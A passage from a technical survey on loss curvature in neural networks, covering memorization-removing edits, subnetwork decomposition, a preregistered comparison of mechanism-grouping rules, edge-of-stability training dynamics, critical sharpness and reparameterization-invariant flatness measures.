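With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 noise features, this factor is $0.11$. But useful features can be identified from the eigenvalues only if their variance exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, or $1.32$ here. Weaker useful features mix with the noise, so an edit that removes directions with low eigenvalues removes these features too. Editing the language model may have harmed arithmetic and recall of rare facts in the same way.

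The method can also restore a lost ability. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The models first learned to handle new rules and later overfitted to the rules in their training set. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors of a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, but the same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse.

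This evidence does not show that memorization and skill are fully separate in language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that in the Pythia models the two emerge at about the same time, early in training, and appear to depend on each other. Like Bernstein and colleagues, *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) treats memorization as fitting directions unrelated to the main signal, but it says that word-for-word recitation may involve other mechanisms.

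### Learning directions from gradients

Eigenvectors are perpendicular, so a two-dimensional space can have only two of them. A network can store five features in two dimensions if few are active at once, and the eigenvectors then can't match the features one for one. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and instead requires that each example use only a few of them.

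Their method pairs each example $x$ with a reference output $y_r$, which is the model's output on another random example. It takes the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs,

$$g=\nabla_\theta D(f(x,\theta),\,y_r),$$

which shows how the weights would have to change to move one output towards or away from the other. The method then learns two matrices. $V_{\text{in}}$ converts the gradient into a score for each candidate direction, and the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions themselves, which the paper calls subnetworks. Training minimizes

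$$\frac{\|g-V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,g\|}{\|g\|},$$

where $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest scores in each batch, usually the top 10%. Without $\Lambda$, the best directions for squared error would span the same space as the leading eigenvectors of the covariance of these gradients. Sparsity is what singles out particular directions within that space.

The method worked well on toy networks with known parts. In a network that stores five features in two hidden dimensions, it found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a network whose features share weights, the error was 6.4%, and the weights in each subnetwork closely tracked the true coefficients ($r^2=0.92$). In a deeper network that squares its inputs, it found the right five subnetworks, but the error was 32%, probably because the 10% limit allowed fewer than one subnetwork per example. Moving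 the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the corresponding output, although large moves began to affect other outputs.

Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model, trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. Some responded to recognizable patterns, such as the word "you" after "Thank". The reconstruction error was 40%. The main text shows ten favourites that the researchers picked, and the appendix lists all 100. On an image classifier the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never active. The researchers call these results primarily qualitative. A list of matching phrases shows only that a direction responds to a pattern, not that it is a complete circuit.

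### A preregistered test on known mechanisms

William Mayner, at Goodfire, tested directly whether curvature can group weights into mechanisms. The test builds on parameter decomposition, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines as splitting a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, so that any one input needs as few of them as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. A mechanism may involve several matrices, so a further step is needed to group the subcomponents that belong together.

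The usual rule for grouping subcomponents is coactivation, which puts together those that the model needs on the same inputs. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared it with rules based on gradients and curvature, including Fisher similarity, which compares how subcomponents affect the model's output. Before the test, Mayner predicted that Fisher similarity would beat coactivation and at least match K-FAC.

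The main test used 20 small networks from four families whose mechanisms are known from their weights. The table shows agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The middle column gives the probability that a rule ranks a pair from the same mechanism above a pair from different ones. The last column covers a separate benchmark of 27 constructed decompositions.

| Grouping rule | Agreement, 20 networks | Pairs ranked correctly | Agreement, constructed benchmark |
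|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 99.7% | 0.00 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 94.2% | 0.31 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.01 | 42.2% | 0.36 |

The prediction failed on the 20 networks. Fisher similarity did no better than a random shuffle, and it did worse than coactivation in every family. Mayner had expected the opposite and had fixed the main comparison in advance, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

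K-FAC scored 0.80 on the five networks decomposed with a newer method, so its overall average implies an average of only about 0.06 on the other 15. Its high pair score is also less useful than it looks, because wrong pairs far outnumber correct ones. With 100 mechanisms of two subcomponents each, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones. If just 5% of the wrong pairs rank above a typical correct one, that is about ten wrong pairs for every correct pair.

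The networks suit coactivation because the benchmark identifies each mechanism by the input feature it serves, even across layers. The parts of a mechanism should therefore be needed on the same inputs almost by definition. Coactivation also depends on a threshold if the rule counts each subcomponent as either on or off. At a threshold of 0.01, the default in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, agreement fell to 0.76.

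On the constructed benchmark, coactivation carried no information about the true groups, and both curvature rules recovered some of them. Mayner treats this as a diagnostic for one recipe, because a rule with no signal is easy to beat. The result does show that Fisher similarity contains some information about mechanisms. As one would expect, Fisher similarity fails when two mechanisms respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output. In constructed cases of this kind, with independent inputs, coactivation scored 0.48 higher.

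### The same comparison in a language model

Mayner also planned a test on a language model with 67 million parameters. The original plan required test documents that did not overlap with the others, but the data no longer had document labels. Mayner therefore amended the plan before computing any test results and held out 196 text sequences until the end.

The main test switched on groups of subcomponents and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the intact model's, comparing the grouping rules over the same range of total rank. Average divergence was lowest for coactivation. It was 0.0109 higher for K-FAC and 0.0113 higher for Fisher similarity. A control that ignored gradient direction was only 0.0070 higher than coactivation, so both curvature rules did worse than a rule meant to be uninformative.

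Two further tests covered closing a bracket and choosing the right possessive pronoun. In the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups chosen by coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, while removing those chosen by K-FAC lowered it by 1.8. Switching on only the coactivation groups restored almost all of the lost log-probability, while the K-FAC groups restored almost none.

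These behavioural results are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing the coactivation groups also disrupted unrelated text far more. On the bracket test, removing them caused about 6 nats (natural-log units) more disruption than with another gradient-based rule. A group containing much of the network would produce the same pattern, because nearly every behaviour would depend on it and switching it on would restore nearly all of them. The main test is more convincing because it compares the rules at equal rank.

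Coactivation may group the subcomponents well, but the subcomponents themselves may not be the network's true parts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that running the same decomposition from two different random starting points is not expected to give exactly the same subcomponents. On one narrow set of inputs, a decomposition made for those inputs had 77 active subcomponents, while the decomposition of the same model on its full data used at least 1,708.

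### Why the two results can both be right

Average curvature measures how much the data use each direction, but it can miss which directions are used together. Suppose two networks each have four parameters. In the first, half the examples have gradients $(\pm1,\pm1,0,0)$ and the other half $(0,0,\pm1,\pm1)$, with independent random signs. In the second, the two halves have gradients $(\pm1,0,\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1,0,\pm1)$. The first network pairs parameters 1 and 2, and the second pairs 1 and 3, but the average outer product of the gradients is half the identity matrix in both. A method that uses only this average cannot recover the pairs, however accurately it estimates the matrix. Coactivation recovers them, and a sparse method such as that of Chrisman and colleagues can too, because both use the individual examples.

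The edit can delete memorized text if memorized passages depend somewhat more heavily on a large set of flat directions, as the differences of 23% and 26% suggest, even if no single direction is specific to one passage. Mayner's results therefore don't undermine the edit, but its success isn't evidence that a single curvature eigenvector corresponds to a circuit or a stored sentence.

Bernstein and colleagues came closest to testing single memories. They computed the Fisher matrix of one example and removed its leading eigenvectors from the weights. Removing nine eigenvectors for one mislabelled image left 99.8% of the memorized wrong labels intact. Doing the same for one noise image reduced accuracy across all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while removals for ordinary images hardly affected other ordinary images. The memorized noise images evidently shared some directions, even though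 they had nothing in common that could help the network predict their labels.

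## Curvature and the stability of training

Predicting whether a training run will become unstable requires only the largest eigenvalues, which are the easiest part of a spectrum to estimate. There is no need to know what any eigenvector represents. On a quadratic loss, a short calculation gives the highest stable learning rate. In real networks, the largest eigenvalue often rises until the learning rate in use is close to this limit and then stays near that level, which the calculation does not predict.

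### The limit on a quadratic loss

Take a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$. Its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\lambda\theta=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

The distance from the minimum shrinks if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which for positive curvature means $\eta<2/\lambda$. With a curvature of $4$, the learning rate must be below $0.5$. At $0.4$ the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is $-0.6$, so the parameter overshoots the minimum but lands closer each time. At $0.5$ it jumps back and forth forever, and at $0.6$ the factor is $-1.4$ and the parameter diverges.

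With many parameters, the component along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows this rule separately, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. A negative eigenvalue makes the factor greater than one at every learning rate. For the eigenvalue of $-0.85$ in the hand-worked Hessian, the factor is $1+0.85\eta$, so lowering $\eta$ slows the growth along that eigenvector but doesn't stop it.

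Adam changes the limit in two ways. It rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant eigenvalue is that of the preconditioned Hessian, the preconditioned sharpness. It also averages recent gradients. With averaging factor $\beta$, one dimension of the update becomes $m\leftarrow\beta m+(1-\beta)\lambda\theta$ followed by $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta m$. Eliminating $m$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\big(1+\beta-(1-\beta)\eta\lambda\big)\theta_t-\beta\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

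At the limit, the parameter flips sign at every step without growing. Substituting $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_{t-1}=-\theta_t$ gives $\eta\lambda=2(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$. For the usual $\beta=0.9$, the limit is $38/\eta$. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same value for Adam. Kalra and colleagues prove that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, changes $2/\eta$ to $2/\eta-\gamma$. For a typical strength of $\gamma=0.1$ and a learning rate of $0.0003$, this lowers the limit by less than 0.002%.

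### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that during full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole data set at each step, the sharpness tends to rise until it is close to the limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there (recounted in Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*). The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the state it leads to is called the edge of stability. At the edge of stability, the loss no longer falls at every step, but it keeps falling over longer periods.

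On a quadratic loss, gradient descent would diverge once the sharpness $\lambda$ exceeded $2/\eta$. Real networks avoid this because their curvature varies with the parameters. Suppose the parameters bounce a distance $x$ to either side of a central point along the sharpest eigenvector. The average loss over the bounce is about $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ higher than at the centre, and $\lambda$ depends on where the centre is. Gradient descent therefore pushes the centre towards lower curvature, with a force that grows as $x^2$. The bounce grows until this push brings the sharpness back below $2/\eta$, and then it shrinks. Alex Damian and colleagues described this self-stabilization in 2022. It comes from the cubic term of the loss, which a quadratic model leaves out.

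That explanation of why sharpening stops does not cover what causes it. To look for the cause, Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers from the same initial parameters with ten optimizers and dozens of learning rates. They multiplied each learning rate by the optimizer's overall gain, since some forms of momentum take steps ten times as long as the nominal rate would imply. After this correction, the loss and sharpness curves of all ten optimizers nearly coincided until each optimizer reached its own edge of stability. Two kinds of momentum with the same gain followed the same curve but left it at different points. The shape of the curve differed between architectures.

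Lee and Lee conclude that sharpening is a property of the model and its loss, while the optimizer determines where it ends. Sharpening doesn't always happen. In their runs the sharpness fell at first, and it never rose above its starting value when the learning rate was high enough to put the edge of stability below that value. Every run had 200,000 steps, so the runs with low learning rates may have stopped earlier along a common path, which fits the conclusion. But the experiments used one image data set and one large batch size and left out Adam's rescaling, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

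### Tracking the largest eigenvalue

Running power iteration from a random vector at every training step would take too many curvature products. Ramasinghe and colleagues start each run from the eigenvector found at the previous step. They prove that the sine of the angle between successive leading eigenvectors is at most the distance the parameters moved, times a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. When training steps are small, the previous eigenvector is therefore a good starting point, and fewer than five products per step are enough.

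With this method they found that loss spikes in billion-parameter transformers coincided with surges in preconditioned sharpness. The surges came mostly during warm-up, when the rising learning rate lowers the sharpness limit. Sharpness also grew with the number of layers. They then trained models whose extra layers initially pass their input through unchanged and become active only later. They report fewer instabilities than with existing remedies and no slower convergence. This is better evidence that sharpness causes instability than the coincidence alone, though adding layers gradually changes more than the sharpness.

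One weakness is that power iteration finds a negative eigenvalue if that eigenvalue has the largest magnitude, as it did for the Adam-rescaled Hessian mentioned earlier. The convergence analysis ignores this case.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid curvature products altogether. They take the update direction $\Delta$ that the optimizer has already computed and look for the critical learning rate $\eta_c$, the smallest one at which a step along $\Delta$ would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$. The search has two stages:

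1. Try a learning rate. If the loss falls, keep doubling the rate until the loss rises. If it rises, keep halving until it falls. This traps $\eta_c$ between two values that differ by a factor of two.
2. Test the midpoint and keep the half that contains $\eta_c$. Repeat until the two ends differ by about a sixteenth.

The result from one training step is a good first guess for the next, so the search usually takes five or six forward passes. The search works with fast attention kernels and sharded models because it needs no derivatives beyond those used to compute the update.

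To relate this to the Hessian, expand the loss to second order:

$$L(\theta-\eta\Delta)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,\Delta^\top g+\tfrac12\eta^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

If the curvature along $\Delta$ is positive, the right-hand side exceeds $L(\theta)$ once $\eta$ passes $2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$, where

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\Delta^\top g}$$

is the directional sharpness. For plain gradient descent, $\Delta=g$. Writing $g=\sum_ic_iu_i$ in the eigenvectors of $H$ gives

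$$\lambda_{\text{dir}}=\frac{\sum_ic_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_ic_i^2}\le\lambda_{\max}.$$

The measure is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it equals the largest eigenvalue only if the gradient points along the corresponding eigenvector. The same holds for the preconditioned Hessian when the optimizer rescales the gradient. With momentum, the result is only approximate because the update differs from the current rescaled gradient. $\Delta^\top g$ can then be small, and the ratio can exceed the largest eigenvalue.

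Directional sharpness can therefore miss a sharp direction that the update barely moves along until instability has already begun. Suppose one direction has curvature $100$ and another has curvature $1$, and 1% of the gradient's squared length lies along the sharp one. The directional sharpness is $0.01\times100+0.99\times1=1.99$, which suggests that a learning rate of $0.5$ is safe. The loss does fall on the next step, but the step multiplies the gradient along the sharp direction by $1-50=-49$. That direction now accounts for 99% of the squared length, so the directional sharpness jumps to $99$.

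Kalra and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small image classifiers. Under full-batch training, Hessian sharpness rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. In a language model with about 100 million parameters, trained with Adam and weight decay, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness more closely but stayed below the stability limit. Both measures rose again when the learning rate decayed.

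Kalra and colleagues also measured public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a second stage on 50 billion. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that the model was at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was falling meanwhile, which raised the stability limit. The measurements also used batches about 60 times smaller than the original training, which shifts the limit. Adam's original running averages weren't available, so Kalra and colleagues had to rebuild them.

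### How far ahead a quadratic model can see

The stability limit assumes a quadratic loss, so its usefulness depends on how long a quadratic model stays accurate. Meterez and colleagues tested this on their 168-million-parameter language model, trained on 3 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they replaced the network with its linear approximation, kept the cross-entropy loss, and continued training for another 10% of the token budget. They then repeated the experiment with a quadratic approximation of the loss as well, using the Gauss-Newton matrix so that negative curvature could not make training diverge. In both cases, they evaluated the resulting parameters in the real network.

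The table gives the share of the total token budget over which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. This share can be at most 10%. Batch sizes are in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Batch size and model | From 10% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, linear | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 1, quadratic | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 64, linear | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
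| 64, quadratic | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| 1,024, linear | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,024, quadratic | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

(The paper also lists a starting checkpoint of 100%, after which no training remains, so its labels may be one step too high.)

The quadratic approximations are nearly useless early in training but surprisingly good late in training. This improvement may be partly due to the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its peak in these runs. Smaller steps keep the parameters closer to the point where the approximation is exact. With a constant learning rate, the approximations matched the real loss very poorly even late in training. The result therefore supports using quadratic approximations at the end of a decaying schedule, but not early in training, when most abilities first appear.

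### The shape of the spectrum

In the same study's deep Lanczos runs, the Adam-rescaled curvature of these quadratic problems has a spectrum that splits into a head and a tail at batch sizes of 1 and 64. The head has about as many eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary has tokens (8,192), and its eigenvectors lie mostly in the output layer, which turns the final internal state into a score for each token. The split disappears at a batch size of 1,024, probably because Adam's rescaling cancels more of the output layer's curvature when batches are large.

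The eigenvalues beyond the head follow the power-law tail used in earlier estimates. The $i$-th eigenvalue falls roughly as $1/i^{0.96}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and more slowly, as $1/i^{0.65}$, for the Hessian. The exponent was the same at all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling, and the spectra changed little over the second half of training. The tail eigenvectors spread over all layers roughly in proportion to layer size.

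Meterez and colleagues also estimated how much the loss could still fall along each eigenvector. In a quadratic model, minimizing along eigenvector $u_i$ alone would lower the loss by $(u_i^\top g)^2/2\lambda_i$. For the rescaled Gauss-Newton matrix, this amount fell only as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$. If that rate held over all 168 million directions, the sharpest 8,192, which include those that limit the learning rate, would account for only 0.01–0.04% of the possible improvement.

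This may be why sharpness is a poor guide to the quality of a language model. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian predicts generalization during training, while sharpness measures that work for image models are nearly useless for language models. The spectra that Meterez and colleagues measured barely changed after the halfway point of training, so the power law may vary too little late in training to be a useful predictor, though the two studies may have fitted different parts of the spectrum.

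### Noise lowers the limit

Language models train on small batches, and the curvature differs from batch to batch. In one dimension, let $\lambda$ be the mean curvature and $\sigma^2$ its variance between single examples. A batch of $B$ examples has curvature $h$ with variance $\sigma^2/B$, and each step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\eta h)^2\big]=(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}.$$

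This is below one when

$$\eta<\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2/B}.$$

For large batches, the limit on the learning rate is $2/\lambda$. For small batches, stability requires $\eta/B<2\lambda/\sigma^2$, so halving the batch size halves the limit. With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=100$, the limit is $1.98$ for batches of 10,000, $1$ for batches of 100, and $0.02$ for single examples. A run can therefore be close to instability while its sharpness is far below $2/\eta$. The Poggio Lab at MIT also notes in a blog post that, under stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness of the full-batch Hessian typically does not track the limit.

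Meterez and colleagues used this difference to find out which kind of limit applies. From each checkpoint they trained the quadratic model with Adam's rescaling frozen, multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by factors from a quarter to four. Each of the 25 combinations ran for up to 10% of the token budget with ten random seeds. (At batch size 1 the batch could only grow, which left 15 combinations.)

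At batch sizes of 1 and 64, doubling the learning rate and halving the batch size had similar effects, as the noise limit predicts. At 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. Halving the learning rate made the model stable in every case, so each run's learning rate was at most twice the stable limit. The paper concludes that most training takes place at an edge of stability, which is stochastic for small batches and deterministic for large ones.

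The researchers had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single spike in curvature made nearly every combination diverge. Rare tokens cause these spikes. While a token is absent, Adam's running average for its parameters decays towards zero, so the next step divides by a number close to zero.

Halving both the learning rate and the batch size also made some stable settings unstable. The formula above rules this out, but it applies to the average squared distance, which rare events can dominate. If each step multiplies the distance by $0$ or $-2$ with equal probability, the average square doubles at each step, but the distance soon reaches zero in almost every run. Training may be stable only in the weaker sense that the distance shrinks in almost every run.

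### Two studies that disagree about small batches

Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. (An earlier workshop abstract by Cai and colleagues gives 1.7 billion as the largest size.) Their test has four steps:

1. Estimate the most negative eigenvalue of the Adam-rescaled Hessian.
2. Add a penalty on distance from the checkpoint, just strong enough to raise that eigenvalue to zero.
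3. Simulate the optimizer on the resulting quadratic at several learning rates, using the same batches each time.
4. Find the lowest learning rate at which the parameters move further than a very large cutoff.

The first step uses a fresh batch for every Hessian-vector product, which would ruin a Lanczos run. Here, it makes the vector follow the Hessian of all the data on average, avoiding the bias towards overly negative eigenvalues in a single batch.

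At most checkpoints, the learning rate in use was close to the lowest unstable one, a condition called the edge of stability. But a 43-million-parameter model was below the edge for most of training with batches of 256 sequences, and at the edge for much of training with batches of 512 or 1,024. Across five data sets, the batch size at which the edge appeared rose with the largest batch size that still gave a nearly optimal final loss. Runs also left the edge when the learning rate decayed. A learning rate about ten times the estimated stability limit led to a worse final loss.

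| | Meterez and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Learning rate and batch size | Learning rate |
| Curvature | Gauss-Newton matrix | Hessian with a penalty |
| Length of each simulation | Up to 10% of the token budget | 25 or 50 steps |
| Small batches | At a stochastic edge | Below the edge |

Meterez and colleagues argue that the short simulations missed slow instabilities, and the arithmetic supports this. An error must grow by 26% per step to get from a distance of $1$ to the cutoff of $10^5$ within 50 steps. An error that grows by 1% per step needs almost 1,200 steps to reach the cutoff, and after 50 it is only 1.6 times its original size. Their simulations could last about 4,600 steps at a batch size of 64, while the October 2026 version of the other paper still uses 25 or 50.

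The penalty may also hide instability caused by noise. By the formula above, the noise limit for small batches is proportional to $\lambda$, so a penalty twice as large as a direction's curvature triples the maximum stable learning rate for that direction. Cai and colleagues include a noise term in their error bound and point out that this term need not be small. These reasons favour a stochastic edge at small batch sizes, but the direct evidence comes from a single model size. Running the penalized simulation for thousands of steps would help settle the question.

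The studies also disagree about negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that after warm-up the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one, a state they call the edge of convexity. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues at least as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and traced them to one matrix in each feed-forward block. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam's running average is again close to zero.

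The first study's search for negative eigenvalues might miss such neurons. It starts from the optimizer's momentum, which has almost no component along parameters that receive no gradient, and it runs for only 50 to 100 steps. The models also differed in architecture and weight decay, so this explanation is a guess. Starting the search from a random vector would test the explanation.

These limits do not apply unchanged to other optimizers. Muon, which is increasingly popular for language models, replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix. On a one-dimensional quadratic, each step of gradient descent at $\eta\lambda=2$ leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two effects do not occur together under a version of Muon without momentum.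 In models of up to 1 billion parameters, the loss reached the point where a step leaves it unchanged while successive updates were still far from reversing.

### What these measures have predicted

The best-supported predictions concern the learning rate. Sharpness rises when the learning rate decays and falls when it grows, and quadratic simulations identify rates close to the limit. But a temporary rise in loss isn't necessarily bad. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate partway through training in two smaller models, the loss sometimes rose at first but ended lower. Ramasinghe and colleagues found evidence that curvature surges at the same time as loss spikes, which helps diagnose the spikes but doesn't give advance warning of them.

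The result closest to predicting a change in behaviour concerns forgetting during further training. Kalra and colleagues define a relative critical sharpness, based on the learning rate at which an update computed for one loss starts to raise another. They computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematics and the model's pretraining text, without changing the model. A mixture with about 70% pretraining text allowed the highest learning rate before any of the measured losses rose.

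They then trained on a range of mixtures for a billion tokens each. The best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge used about 60% pretraining text. Runs with more mathematics and higher learning rates improved the mathematics score most but reduced general knowledge. A measurement at one checkpoint had roughly predicted the outcome of these runs, though only for one model and one pair of skills.

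None of these studies tested whether curvature signals the onset of a safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception or a loss of refusals. They measured losses, stable learning rates and benchmark scores. Ordinary sharpness seems a poor candidate, because at the deterministic edge its value depends largely on the learning rate, whatever the model is learning. Relative critical sharpness looks more promising. With a loss that measures refusals of harmful requests, it could estimate how large a fine-tuning step the model can take before those refusals weaken. This would work only for behaviours that researchers already know to measure.

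## What an accurate curvature estimate can still miss

Even an exact curvature matrix describes only the quadratic part of the loss, averaged over the data the researcher chose. Its eigenvalues also depend on how the weights of different layers are scaled.

### The same function with different curvature

A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ also multiplies its output by $a$. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights, multiplying the first layer by $a$ and dividing the second by $a$ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to argue against the popular idea that networks with low curvature do better on new data.

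The smallest such network is $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. With one data point $x=1$, label $1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the weights $w_1=w_2=1$ fit the point exactly. The output gradient is $(w_2,w_1)=(1,1)$, and because the residual is zero, the Hessian is the outer product of this vector with itself, which has eigenvalues $2$ and $0$. Rescaling with $a=10$ gives $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, so the output gradient is $(0.1,10)$ and the Hessian has rows $(0.01,1)$ and $(1,100)$. The function is unchanged, but the largest eigenvalue is now $100.01$, about fifty times higher.

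Rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $a^2$, multiplies the second layer's block by $a^2$, and leaves the cross-layer entries unchanged. Dinh and colleagues conclude that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. Transformers can be rescaled similarly even without ReLU units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attention head's value and output matrices affect the network only through their product, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged.

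This is no objection when curvature is used to study training stability, because rescaling also changes the gradient, as *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes. Gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of $1$ on one of the two small networks but only $0.02$ on the other. Adam weakens the effect. If it divides each weight's step by a number proportional to that weight's output gradient, the preconditioned sharpness rises by a factor of 5 instead of 50.

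Rescaling the weights doesn't change influence scores computed without damping, because the inverse Hessian grows as the gradients shrink and the two changes cancel. A fixed amount of damping breaks this cancellation. Damping each layer in proportion to its mean eigenvalue, as the 2023 influence study did with its layerwise approximation, restores it when whole layers are rescaled. Rescaling whole layers also doesn't affect which directions the memorization edit from the section on memorized text selects. It would change a ranking across layers, but the edit ranks directions within one weight matrix, where rescaling multiplies all curvatures by the same factor.

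Comparing the flatness of different networks requires a measure that rescaling does not change. A simple one multiplies each weight's curvature by the weight squared, which gives $1$ for both weights in both versions of the small network. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) propose measures meant to be unaffected by rescaling. But relative flatness can still change if a single hidden unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a factor and its outgoing weights are divided by it. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses an entropy of the Hessian that layer rescaling does not affect, though nonlinear changes of parameters do. It also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalization.

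The meaning of the leading eigenvectors may be more robust than their eigenvalues. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed the spectrum but not the link between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between classes.

### Zero curvature without a flat loss

The Hessian of the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ has rows $(2w_2^2,\,4w_1w_2)$ and $(4w_1w_2,\,2w_1^2)$, so every entry is zero at the origin. The loss is zero along both axes, but along the diagonal it rises as the fourth power of the distance from the origin. A constant loss would have the same Hessian at that point, so the Hessian alone can't be used to tell the two apart.

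Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, describes such points by volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\Lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{k-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $k$ is its multiplicity. In an ordinary bowl the width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so each direction adds $\tfrac12$ to the coefficient. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds $\tfrac14$, and one that has no effect adds nothing.

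For the crossing valleys, the low-loss region is the set where $|w_1w_2|<\sqrt\varepsilon$. Within the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, its area is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big),$$

so $\Lambda=\tfrac12$ and $k=2$. The loss constrains the two parameters about as much as a single quadratic direction would, while the rank of the Hessian suggests no constraint.

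Because of the logarithm, the exponent approaches its limit of $\tfrac12$ very slowly. At a given $\varepsilon$ it is $\tfrac12-1/(2+\ln(1/\varepsilon))$, which is $0.41$ at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and reaches $0.49$ only near $\varepsilon=3\times10^{-43}$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses this loss as a test case and allows for the same kind of shift below $\tfrac12$.

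Measurements on real networks use a nonzero $\varepsilon$, so the scale must be chosen, much like damping. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$, where $c$ is small. For $c=0.1$ the two terms are equal at $w=0.1$, where the loss is $0.0002$. The exponent is close to $\tfrac14$ well above that loss and close to $\tfrac12$ well below it. (They put the crossover at $c^{1/4}$, but the terms are equal at a loss of $2c^4$.) The researchers suggest choosing a scale that suits the question, for example the variation between models trained from different random seeds.

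### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Researchers instead sample parameters near the trained ones, $\theta^*$, much as for Bayesian influence functions. The density is proportional to $e^{-tL(\theta)}$, with a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on distance from $\theta^*$, and the estimate is

$$\hat\Lambda=t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\big).$$

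The inverse temperature $t$ sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps.

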